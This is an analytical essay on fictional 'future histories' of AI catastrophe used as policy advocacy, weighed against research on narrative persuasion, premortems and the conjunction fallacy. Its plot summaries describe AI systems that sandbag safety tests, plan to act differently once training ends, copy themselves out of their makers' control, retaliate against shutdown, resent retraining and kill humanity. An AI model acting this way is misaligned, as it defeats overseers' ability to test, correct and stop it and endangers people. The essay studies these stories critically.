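# Fictional histories of an AI catastrophe as policy advocacy, and whether they change policy attention

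## What a future history of an AI catastrophe is, with the main examples

A future history is a text that describes invented future events as if they had already happened, usually in the voice of a historian, a commission or a survivor. The name comes from American science fiction, where the editor John W. Campbell used it in 1941 for the chronology linking Robert Heinlein's stories. In the past few years, some advocates of stricter AI policy have written future histories in which an AI system has killed a great many people, or everyone, and a narrator explains how companies and governments let it happen. The writers hope that readers, and sometimes lawmakers in particular, will act in time to prevent such a catastrophe.

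The term *superintelligence* recurs in these texts. It means an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI Safety Briefing*, an unsigned handout aimed at the US Congress, defines it almost identically and adds that every major AI company has made it a stated goal. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, uses the term more loosely, as a synonym for "artificial general intelligence", which many researchers reserve for machines of roughly human ability. Some writers doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, are not able to create it.

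*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It does not require superintelligence. In one of the stories below, people lose control of a start-up's software for stirring up crowds.

Few of the writers are novelists. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* (April 2025), worked on governance at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) includes a story, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk. Joshua Clymer, who wrote "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (February 2025), is a technical safety researcher. Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, wrote *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (2025), and David Wood, a British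 futurist, wrote "Dateline: 1st January 2036" (2024). The Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem, has also published a story. The writers' backgrounds show in the texts, long stretches of which read like briefing papers with characters added.

### "Why Congress Slept" and the titles behind it

Searches by title turned up no copy of "Why Congress Slept", so the rest of this report does not describe its contents or reception. Its title states the charge more directly than the other titles do, and appears to echo two well-known books about the approach of the Second World War.

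Winston Churchill's *While England Slept* (1938) was the American edition of a collection of his speeches, most of which warned the House of Commons that Germany was rearming and Britain was not keeping up. John F. Kennedy turned his Harvard thesis into *Why England Slept*, published in the summer of 1940, just after the fall of France. Replacing "England" with "Congress" is a plain accusation that Congress ignored warnings it had the power to act on.

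Kennedy answered the question in his title by putting much of the blame on a British public that did not want to pay for weapons and on the slowness of democracies in peacetime. He argued against making scapegoats of the prime ministers. Anyone who borrows the title also takes on that argument, knowingly or not. If Congress fails to act because voters are not concerned, a story that reaches only members of Congress has the wrong audience.

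Congress faced a similar charge in real life in the first days of 1942, just after Manila fell to Japan. Senator Tom Connally of Texas told his colleagues, "We were not expecting a war, we were not prepared for war." Time, in *The Congress*, answered that Congress had not been prepared "but they had been warned", and cited President Roosevelt's message of a year earlier, in which he said that the dictators would not wait for an American act of war before they attacked. The image of a sleeping legislature has lasted. In September 2026, Hindustan Times ran the headline *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

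The two uses differ because only one refers to a real event. *Time* could say that Congress had been warned because the attack had come and had shown which of the many warnings made in 1941 was right. Kennedy, too, wrote during a war. Someone writing a future history has to invent the event. The story then describes a danger and also presents the people now warning of it as having won a current argument. Churchill's position in 1938 was harder, because he had to argue his case without knowing how it would end.

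### Neighbouring forms

A future history is a kind of text, while *fictional-future framing* is the act of presenting a current policy choice through an invented account of its later consequences. A senator who says at a hearing "It is 2035, and your grandchildren want to know how you voted" uses the framing in one sentence without writing a history. A writer can also produce a long, detailed future history without having any current policy choice in mind, as Heinlein did.

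Future histories are easily confused with several other forms, including the *scenario forecast*, a dated story about the future that its authors offer as one plausible course of events, with reasons and estimates. The simplest way to tell the two apart is to ask what would count as failure. If the events of *AI 2027* do not occur on anything like its dates, that counts against its authors, who accept this and have since revised their timeline. Wood, by contrast, introduces his piece as "a self-unfulfilling scenario", so he can call it a success if New Year's Day 2036 arrives without the catastrophe. That is a sensible aim for a warning, but it means that no course of events could show that the story was mistaken.

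The *premortem* is a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before a project begins, its team supposes that it has already failed, and each member writes down why. Like a future history, a premortem looks back from an imagined failure. But its participants can change the plan, and they do not know beforehand which cause they will find, whereas the writer of a future history knows the cause before starting. Growiec set out to write about a machine that deceives its testers, while a premortem group given the same project might have found a different cause, such as a flooded server room.

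A *historical analogy* uses real events, and the argument is about whether they resemble the present case. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects such analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence. It begins with power asymmetry. When a smarter and better organised newcomer enters a domain, it tends to rebuild the place for its own ends, and the earlier occupants cannot undo the result. A sceptic can dispute the comparison by answering that machines are not conquerors. A future history has no separate precedent to compare with the present case, because one author has invented the whole account.

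A *plain warning* has no plot. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), for example, calls for legal authority, set up in advance, that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. It points out that companies in California have fifteen days to report an AI catastrophe, while no public body has the power to do anything about one. It urges readers to call their representatives and ask, "What is your plan for an AI catastrophe?" The threat in a plain warning can be as large as in the fiction. Samuel Marks, an employee of Anthropic whose remarks Common Dreams reported in September 2026, said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He gave no date, villain or description of how it would happen.

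### The parts of a future history

A complete future history of an AI catastrophe has six parts. It has a narrator and a date from which the narrator speaks. A chain of causes leads from the reader's present to the disaster, and the author blames a decision in that chain. The author shows or implies an alternative ending in which that decision went the other way, then asks for a law, a treaty, a protest, or at least a change of mind. Not every text has all six parts, and the missing ones are often informative.

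The Israel Democracy Institute's *Man vs. Machine* (2024) has nearly all of the genre's usual features. It opens with António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressing dignitaries five months after a thirteen-day "Artificial Intelligence Crisis" that ran from 4 to 16 December 2023. The narrative then recounts the crisis day by day. A start-up has built QuantumCognet, a system trained to influence people to act in specific places, and has tested it on a Paris suburb for a prospective customer. The system escapes its makers' control and keeps doing what they trained it to do, but on a global scale. The founders fly to Beijing. The director of the CIA blames China and Russia, and for some days the President does too. On the sixth day the National Security Agency tries to switch the system off, and it retaliates against the agency's communications. The technology companies refuse to help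 until the UN Security Council grants them worldwide immunity. They then build a tool that closes the cloud accounts on which QuantumCognet runs, but by then some 200,000 people have died.

The story mentions Congress in only one sentence. Sam Altman, here a former head of OpenAI, complains to his fellow executives that he had proposed an international body to oversee AI, "but Congress was paralyzed and failed to act", and that the companies are now being blamed. This is the closest any of these works comes to the accusation in "Why Congress Slept", and the rest of the story does not really support it. Guterres says at the outset that AI turned out not to be a problem of internal regulation. The Secretary of State concludes that America had no doctrine for such a crisis, and the Director of National Intelligence regrets that nobody had set up communication channels or worked through possible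 scenarios. An American statute might have stopped the start-up, but the story focuses on treaties, alliances and how Washington and Beijing talk to each other during an emergency.

Wood's narrator is the purest example, an artificial intelligence that survived the general ruin because it was cut off from every network. It writes down its recollections on 1 January 2036, with its power running low and no humans left to read them. "Humanity had plenty of warnings, but paid them insufficient attention", it begins, and it then describes seven. The first four are real: the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, and Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting software. Wood summarises several of them as equations in words, such as "Flawed corporate culture + Faulty hardware + Out-of-control software = Catastrophe".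 The fifth warning, on the manipulation of elections, starts with facts from 2016 and becomes fiction around 2024. The sixth is an engineered virus, Covid-28, which kills nearly a billion people, and the seventh is a religious movement, QAnon-29, which comes within minutes of setting off a nuclear exchange. The tone stays the same throughout, so readers who have accepted the four true cases may accept the invented ones more readily.

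Many people share the blame in Wood's story. Politicians sign pledges they do not mean. A grand UN assembly in the spring of 2025, titled "AI: the people decide", discusses bias and unemployment but never reaches the dangers of the next generation of systems. Behind the scenes, "accelerationists", who want advanced AI as fast as possible, encourage this distraction. This makes the story's politics awkward, since readers who work on algorithmic discrimination will find themselves among the dupes. The causal explanation is also weakest where it matters most, at the end of humanity. The narrator says that too little data survives and offers a reconstruction made up of a climate emergency, a revived virus and nuclear weapons that launch because of buggy software. Historians do write this way about gaps in the record, but here the gap lets Wood avoid the hardest part of the explanation.

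Growiec tells his story through several voices, in eighteen short chapters made up of conversations, news bulletins, public announcements by the AI and, most effectively, its hidden monologues. Lee, an engineer at OpenAI, shares his worries with a colleague, who tells him he can always email management and schedule a meeting. The new model, OnionAI, leaves instructions for its next version to avoid a "Critical" rating in any risk category, keep many of its wrong answers, and behave as if it were still in training until training is certainly over. The managers discuss whether the model may be feigning mediocrity in its safety tests, but approve the launch two days later. It copies itself to 1,442 locations in 112 countries. Years later, under another name and in control of most of the economy, it puts medical nanorobots into the food supply. At 13:00 UTC on 16 May 2034 it uses them to kill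 85 per cent of humanity, painlessly and, in its own view, for humanity's benefit; the rest survive until August 2036.

The story clearly blames the board's decision to release the model. Two years after the killings, Lee wonders whether he might have sabotaged the training or organised a protest, and his wife tells him that the board released the model, not him. The only alternative ending is a joke between engineers, one of whom supposes that in some parallel universe Vice President Vance and Xi Jinping reach an agreement, "But not in ours."

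Growiec's second story, *Agent 002* (2025), switches to the point of view of the AI, which narrates throughout. The AI, a product of a company called Misanthropic, went on sale on Christmas Eve 2028 and describes its training as a repeated lobotomy. It has just learned that its makers are working on a successor. It resents humanity, unlike Wood's machine, which mourns it. A reader may well end up taking the AI's side, which is odd for a story whose subtitle describes it as an account of how AI might destroy humanity.

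*AI 2027* is the best known of the group, and Vice President Vance has said he read it. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI agents to speed up development of the next. In the autumn of 2027 its staff find evidence that the newest, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government figures must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings, and no other work in the group tells its alternative ending at full length. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead over China, and by about 2030 AI systems have wiped out humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning. Humanity survives, but a very small group of people holds an alarming amount of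 power.

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company named Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable escapes, gathers money and computing power, and spreads an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and eventually everyone dies. Clymer's story follows a similar course over a shorter span. Under pressure from rivals, a company called OpenEye hands more and more of its research to a system, U3, whose thinking its staff can no longer check.

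| Work | Narrator | Date of events | Causal chain | Blamed decision | Alternative ending | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Unnamed, in the present tense | 2025 to about 2030 | AI speeds up AI research and deceives its makers | A committee keeps a suspect system in use | Told in full | None in the scenario |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The authors | Near future, no year | Sable escapes, spreads disease, outgrows humanity | Building such a system at all | None in the story | A worldwide halt, argued in other chapters |
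| Clymer | Unnamed, after a foreword by Clymer | About two years from early 2025 | U3 takes over the research meant to control it | A company under competitive pressure trusts what it cannot check | None | Nothing specific |
| Israel Democracy Institute | Unnamed, introduced by a UN address | December 2023 | Crowd-influencing software starts riots worldwide | States have no doctrine; Congress fails to act | None | Conventions, alliances, crisis channels |
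| Wood | An isolated AI | Looks back from 1 January 2036 | Ignored warnings, then virus and nuclear war | Leaders neglect each warning; accelerationists obstruct | Listed, not told | Fourteen proposals |
| Growiec, first story | Several voices | About 2030 to 2036 | OnionAI hides its abilities, spreads, kills | A board approves release | A passing joke | Join protests |

The writers rarely single out legislators for blame. They mostly blame companies, sometimes a President and his advisers, and Wood blames nearly everybody. This may reflect what the writers know best, since several of them have worked in or near AI laboratories and none has made a career in a legislature. A title like "Why Congress Slept" suggests an account of how Congress failed, but the form's advocates have mostly written about failures elsewhere. A member of Congress who reads Growiec learns in some detail how a product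 launch could go wrong, but very little about which bill, in which committee, would have prevented it.

The requests also tend to appear outside the fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international halt in the chapters around their story. In a closing note, "From the Author", Growiec asks readers to join protests by the campaign group PauseAI or similar groups. Wood maintains the fiction a little longer. Aliens revive his narrator and allow it to send one message back to 2024, which is the document itself, with fourteen proposals attached. Some are policies, such as sharing key safety information as a public good and agreeing in advance on "canary signals" that would trigger action. Others are closer to hopes, such as the hope that people at every level of society will become more open and compassionate.

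Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their scenario, the most famous in the field, without a policy request, and said that the slowdown ending was not a recommendation. Fifteen months later, in July 2026, Kokotajlo presented a policy essay, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It recommends a deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly and disclose "everything but the model weights". (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it.)

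The writers also differ in how they treat living people. The Israel Democracy Institute's author invents dialogue, mostly unflattering, for Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, Mark Zuckerberg and a dozen others. Zuckerberg, for example, says that governance will come in time and that until then "we can keep making money". Growiec has Altman unveil OnionAI to the press, and apologises in advance to anyone whose views he has got wrong. *AI 2027* and Clymer instead use the invented names OpenBrain and OpenEye, which informed readers will recognise, without accusing a real company of killing anyone. Real names make a story vivid but also date it. The Situation Room scenes with Biden's cabinet became outdated when it left office in January 2025.

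### Hard cases

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast rather than a future history as defined above, because its narrator does not look back on the events. The text moves forward month by month in the present tense, and a reader who reaches the fork, unlike a historian, does not know what is coming. Its authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They drew on tabletop exercises and expert comments and published separate research papers defending their estimates, so the scenario should be judged as a forecast.

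People nevertheless use the forecast for fictional-future framing. For example, an advocate might give a congressman the race ending and say that the present course leads there. This presents one branch of the forecast as the consequence of a policy choice, and leaves out the estimates and the other branch. It therefore helps to distinguish the kind of text, which the authors decide, from how it is used, which they have little say in.

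*Survival Without Dignity* has every formal feature of a future history of an AI catastrophe, but in it the world survives by accident. A man falls into a coma in 2024 and wakes on 26 January 2045, and a visitor called Anthony sits by his hospital bed and tells him, in the past tense, what happened. AI systems won legal personhood, but because companies had trained them abroad, they counted as immigrants and had to queue for the same capped work visas as everyone else. A solar flare took down the power grid and made the Amish fashionable, which reversed the fall in the birth rate. A rogue superintelligence began to dismantle the planets, but it obeyed Californian law and had to stop because billionaires had holiday homes on Mercury and Venus, and the law protected residents' views. The man keeps reacting with the alarm of the usual AI catastrophe story ("Oh my god"), which Anthony finds very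 funny.

This satire is a good future history, but it doesn't present a policy choice or call for action. If it has an argument, it is that history seldom follows the neat causal chain that earnest versions depend on. The one exception comes just before Anthony leaves the room, when he remembers to mention a pandemic in 2035 that killed 1.3 billion people because "no one really did anything after COVID". For two sentences, the satire becomes the kind of story it mocks, in which people die because no one prepared for a known danger.

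The essay *Strong Artificial Intelligence* includes a dated vignette in an otherwise ordinary discussion. On 27 May 2030 an American AI takes over the country's defence systems, its Chinese counterpart responds within hours, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology, which returns humanity to the seventeenth century overnight. The vignette is in the present tense and lasts about a paragraph. It makes more sense to call this an illustration than a future history, since otherwise every textbook example with a year attached would qualify. *Europe 2031* unfolds much more slowly. It opens in January 2025 in the Brussels office of Florence Dubois, a fictional 28-year-old official at the European Commission, on the morning when the Chinese firm DeepSeek releases its R1 model. Like Wood, *Europe 2031* starts with real events that the reader can check and continues into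 fiction, but its main character works in the kind of office where AI rules are written, which brings the story closer to lawmaking than most.

The Israel Democracy Institute's story may be an alternate history rather than a future history. It is dated 1 June 2024, which fits a speech given five months after the crisis and may be part of the fiction. If the story was also published that day, the riots it describes in December 2023 were already in the past for every reader. It still belongs with the other examples because it serves the same purpose, using an invented past disaster to represent one that might happen in the future. Setting the disaster in the past has the small advantage that readers can't object to it as a forecast.

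### Why the writers chose fiction

Growiec explains most fully why he wrote his story. He writes that many people cannot imagine the end of humanity, and that when someone raises it, they treat it as science fiction, as something in the very distant future, or as beyond their control. He thinks this reaction is natural and good for one's peace of mind, but possibly fatal. His story is meant to overcome it by showing how a friendly AI assistant could become humanity's killer within a few to a dozen years. In his closing note, he lists the research ideas he built into the story, such as deceptive alignment (a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later), and says that getting from today's developments to his plot takes only "a bit of extrapolation".

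That last claim is too strong. The list shows that each ingredient has a literature behind it, but not that the ingredients combine in the way Wood describes, and the brain-repairing nanorobots require much more than a bit of extrapolation. His method is also somewhat paradoxical, since he answers the complaint that AI catastrophe is science fiction by writing science fiction. Wood saw this difficulty, and he ends his appendix by insisting that appearing in a science fiction scenario does not refute an idea. He is right, although it does not make the idea more likely either.

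Clymer is more guarded. He says in the foreword that the story is not a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be as fast or as hard to control as he describes. It is his worst nightmare, drawn from the most devastating futures he still finds plausible, and he hopes a little foresight will keep it fictional. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they claim no confidence about how it would happen. They present Sable's story as one of many possible routes, and include it because an argument is hard to take in without an example. The distinction is logically fair but hard to keep in mind while reading. A reader who finds the disease in the story far-fetched is likely to doubt the conclusion too, even though Yudkowsky and Soares don't base it on the story.

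Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario partly as a way of thinking. They compare the exercise to a war game over Taiwan, where nobody expects a real war to follow the game, but having to fill in the whole picture raises questions and connections that an abstract discussion misses. Concrete predictions also let others check years later who was right. These reasons have little to do with persuasion, though the scenario became the field's best-known piece of persuasion.

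A note at the end of *Survival Without Dignity*, apparently by its author, describes the piece as "a good joke" and expresses the hope that it will make the idea of muddling through "more sticky in people's minds". All these writers probably wanted their ideas to stick, whatever other aims they state. A reader of Wood's blog congratulated him on outdoing even the bleakest of his contemporaries, without mentioning the last parts of his piece. Wood replied that those parts were meant to suggest ways of avoiding the bleak outcome.

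## Why a catastrophe told as past history can seem more likely

People who write these stories want readers to finish them more worried about a real event than when they started. A story could do this by absorbing readers, so that they stop arguing with it, and by giving them a ready explanation of how the disaster came about. Readers would then find the disaster easier to picture and so think it more likely. A narrator speaking from 2036 can add the impression that the signs were there all along, and invented details can make the events feel real. Fear can also persuade readers, but through a separate process. Psychologists have tested most of these links, usually with stories about subjects unrelated to AI.

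### Absorption in a story

*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, during which readers tend to counter-argue less. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories change beliefs through this absorption, and devised a questionnaire to measure readers' imagery, feeling and attention. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, with 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story and thought better of its sympathetic characters.

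That result alone doesn't show whether absorption or agreement came first, since someone who already agrees with a story may become absorbed in it more easily. In a later experiment, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that interfered with absorption, and those readers adopted less of the story's outlook. They also found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made little difference. This matters for future histories because their readers know the disaster has not happened.

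In another of the experiments, 69 readers looked for false notes in the text, and the more absorbed readers found fewer. That result may please an advocate, but it should worry a reader who wants to know whether the story's chain of causes would hold in reality.

Familiar settings seem to help draw readers in. For *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), Green had 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man attending a reunion at his college fraternity. Students who were more absorbed in the story tended to find it more realistic, and those who knew something about its themes from their own lives were more absorbed. A congressional aide might therefore respond more strongly to a scene in a committee room than to one in a data centre, but would also be more likely to notice mistakes about how the committee works.

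### How much stories change minds

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled the experiments on whether people who encounter a story move towards its point of view. They found a correlation of .17 for beliefs, from 37 studies with 7,376 participants. The correlations were .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five studies.

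To see what .17 means, suppose that half the people in an experiment read a story, and that half of all the participants end up accepting its main claim. About 58 in every 100 readers would then accept the claim, against about 42 in every 100 of the others. That difference would matter to a campaign that reached millions of people, but it is much smaller than the effect people have in mind when they say that a novel changed history. About 97 per cent of the variation in what participants believed had other sources.

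The evidence from health campaigns is less encouraging. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only .063 between narrative and persuasion, equivalent by the same conversion to 53 in 100 against 47. Audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not, and the future histories of AI are nearly all text. Health differs from AI policy in many ways, though. For example, most people have views about their own bodies before any campaign reaches them.

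An advocate with ten minutes of a legislator's time also needs to know whether a story works better than a plain argument. In fourteen studies that compared stories with other kinds of message, stories had more influence on attitudes and intentions straight after reading. When the researchers measured again later, stories still had more influence on both, and by then on behaviour too. Research on popular entertainment has also found effects that last for weeks. Green and Appel (2024), who reviewed two decades of work on transportation, write more cautiously that stories change people "at least temporarily".

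In those fourteen studies, however, neither kind of message did better than the other at changing beliefs. Beliefs matter most here, because the question is how likely people think a catastrophe is. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015), also on health, reported a compatible result. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on intentions. Zebregs and colleagues suggest that this is because beliefs depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. If the same holds for AI, a future history would do less to convince a sceptic than to motivate someone who already half believes in the danger but has done nothing about it.

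### Supposing that it has already happened

None of this depends on telling the story as history. The evidence people cite for that choice concerns *prospective hindsight*, imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. In the original experiments, published in *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to give reasons for a past or future event, which some had to treat as certain and others as merely possible. Those who treated it as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons.

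The certainty appears to have produced the effect, with the tense adding little or nothing. If so, a narrator who looks back from 2036 has no advantage over one who describes the same events as they unfold. *AI 2027*, which runs forward in the present tense, presents each event as firmly as Wood's recollections do. The past tense may still help the writer. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) reports that people imagine future events more generically than past ones, and suggests that this is partly because real events constrain how people picture the past. A writer posing as a historian may feel obliged to supply a date, a place and a name where a forecaster would write "at some point", although no real events constrain an invented past and the writer has to supply that constraint.

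Later writers have misreported the 30 per cent figure as a gain in ability. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein cited the research in support of his method and wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. Such a count can hardly show a gain in forecasting accuracy, since a person who gives thirteen bad reasons instead of ten is no better at forecasting. Klein's version has spread into research papers. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still presents the 30 per cent as a gain in ability.

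Later experiments on premortems give better reasons to take the method seriously. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose study Collins describes, gave teams of four to six people 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem, and a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and they more often spotted the rare, serious problems that the planners of the real project had missed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that imagining failure helps people see real risks, though it tested engineers on an engineering plan that could be checked against a historical case.

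Peabody's thesis, *Improving Planning* (2017), has more mixed results. Fifty-two army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they had used a premortem, and the exercises took them no longer. When 72 people evaluated an engineering plan, a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case. In a third experiment, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, it did produce more reasons.

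The most consistent finding is that a premortem reduces confidence in a plan. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who reviewed a university's response to a security breach, while students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ from a control group. An advocate who thinks the government is complacent about AI would want this effect. But in the lockdown study, confidence also rose most in the premortem group once participants had proposed solutions. A lawmaker who reads about a disaster and then about a bill to prevent it might come to feel that the problem is under control.

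*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, but it also made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. It did not change what they did. By analogy, a senator who imagines an AI catastrophe may find it easy to blame Chinese recklessness or corporate greed. The title "Why Congress Slept" seems to promise a story that blames Congress. Such a story would have to work against that tendency, which is perhaps a reason to name the legislature so bluntly.

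Participants in all these experiments came up with the reasons themselves, so the results don't show that reading someone else's explanation, as Growiec's readers do, has the same benefits. The setting also differs. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, describe holding premortems in government "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". They feared that support for the strategy would suffer if the press or Congress learned of an exercise. A future history, by contrast, is published in the hope that the press and Congress will notice it.

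### Explaining an event, and knowing how it ended

An explanation of an event can affect readers even if they don't believe the event has happened. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for public office. Those who explained an event then rated it as more likely, even when the researchers had told them from the start that it was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had become of the patient. Imagining an event, without explaining it, can also make it seem more likely. Before the American election of 1976, John Carroll found that people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory was more likely than did people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning.

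The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. If so, the effect should weaken when imagining is hard, and it does. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or failing in an exam. Some did this before the exam and others just after learning their grades. Both what the students thought about and how hard they found it to think of enough items mattered. Three ways to fail come to mind easily and make failure seem likely, but a student struggling to think of a twelfth may conclude that failure is not so likely. Someone told to list a dozen ways people could lose control of AI might react similarly, whereas a well-written story spares the reader that effort.

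*Hindsight bias* is a separate effect, though people often confuse the two. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes it as the inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and counts more than 800 papers on it, covering subjects from labour disputes to medical diagnoses. Two studies from the 1970s began this research. In one of them, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, then asked them after the visit to recall their estimates. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) recounts that people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later remembered thinking it likely.

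Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975) came closer to testing something like a future history, since most of the endings it gave readers were false. Fischhoff had several groups read a short passage about an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told each group a different result. Each group judged its own result more probable, given the facts in the passage, than did readers who were told no result. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". But his participants believed the ending they were given, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* in 2026 knows that the catastrophe has not happened. Hindsight bias in the strict sense therefore cannot explain much of a future history's effect on readers. The experiments on explanation are a better guide, because their participants knew that the event was hypothetical.

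Hindsight bias is more relevant to the narrator. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find passages in the news that bias readers, treats it as a property of texts. The signs it lists include the phrase "they should have known" and citing early warnings selectively while ignoring the uncertainty of the time. Wood's opening, in which humanity had plenty of warnings and paid too little attention to them, is close to an example. The charge is fair within the story because Wood made the warnings correct. But the reader lives in the period the narrator is judging, when experts disagree about whether to expect catastrophe and nobody knows which warnings will look foolish in ten years.

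*BAIT* also gives an example of fair retrospection, in which the writer says that analysts disagreed at the time and that the critics turned out to be right. A future history could easily do the same. Its commission of inquiry could report that the same experts had raised three false alarms, or that a sensible senator had good grounds for voting no. Roese and Vohs note that considering other causal explanations of an outcome reduces the bias, and a second ending may have a similar effect. In raffle experiments, people who held three of ten tickets felt more certain of winning when seven others held one ticket each than when a single rival held all seven, although they could state the odds correctly. A history that describes only one catastrophe in full leaves readers to compare it with many vague alternatives, whereas the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives them a specific one.

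### Why added detail misleads

The probability that events A and B both happen can never be greater than the probability that A happens. People regularly break this rule, a mistake Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One of their demonstrations used 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was about 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

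The second group's prediction can come true only if the first group's does too, so the second group should have given the lower figure. No analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. The longer version mentioned Poland, which gave the analysts a reason for a break in relations and let them see how it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought that this explained much of the appeal of scenarios and of the false sense of insight they give.

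A future history of an AI catastrophe usually has many more than two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that one has five, and that a generous reader gives each step a 70 per cent chance if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the whole story has come true so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system that can do most AI research | 70% | 70% |
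| The system acquires aims that its makers did not intend | 70% | 49% |
| It hides those aims from safety tests | 70% | 34% |
| The company releases it | 70% | 24% |
| It gains the means to kill most people, and uses them | 70% | 17% |

The reader found every step likely, but the whole story has only about one chance in six of coming true (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168). Yet the story may have felt more convincing with each step, because the hidden aims explain the passed tests, and the passed tests explain the release. Incidental details lower the probability even more. Growiec dates the killings in his story to the minute, and the chance of a catastrophe at exactly that time is practically nil. No sensible reader would treat the timestamp as a forecast and fault him for it, but it makes the event feel like something that happened.

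The result depends heavily on the reader's estimates. If each step is given a 90 per cent chance, the whole story has a 59 per cent chance, but at 50 per cent a step it has only a 3 per cent chance. Sceptics can also abuse the method, because splitting an event into enough stages and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look impossible. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy. It is easiest to commit when one forgets to estimate each step given the earlier ones. For example, a system that has already formed hidden aims and become good at research is probably also better than most at passing tests, so the estimate for the third step should take that into account.

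There is also a more basic reply, which is that 17 per cent is the probability of this story and tells us little about catastrophe in general. In symbols,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by this route) + P(catastrophe by any other route).

If the story has a 17 per cent chance of happening, catastrophe must be at least that likely. If all the other routes to catastrophe together have a 10 per cent chance, the total is 27 per cent. A story so detailed that its chance is one in a million is compatible with almost any total. Yudkowsky often makes this point with chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which piece will be captured first.

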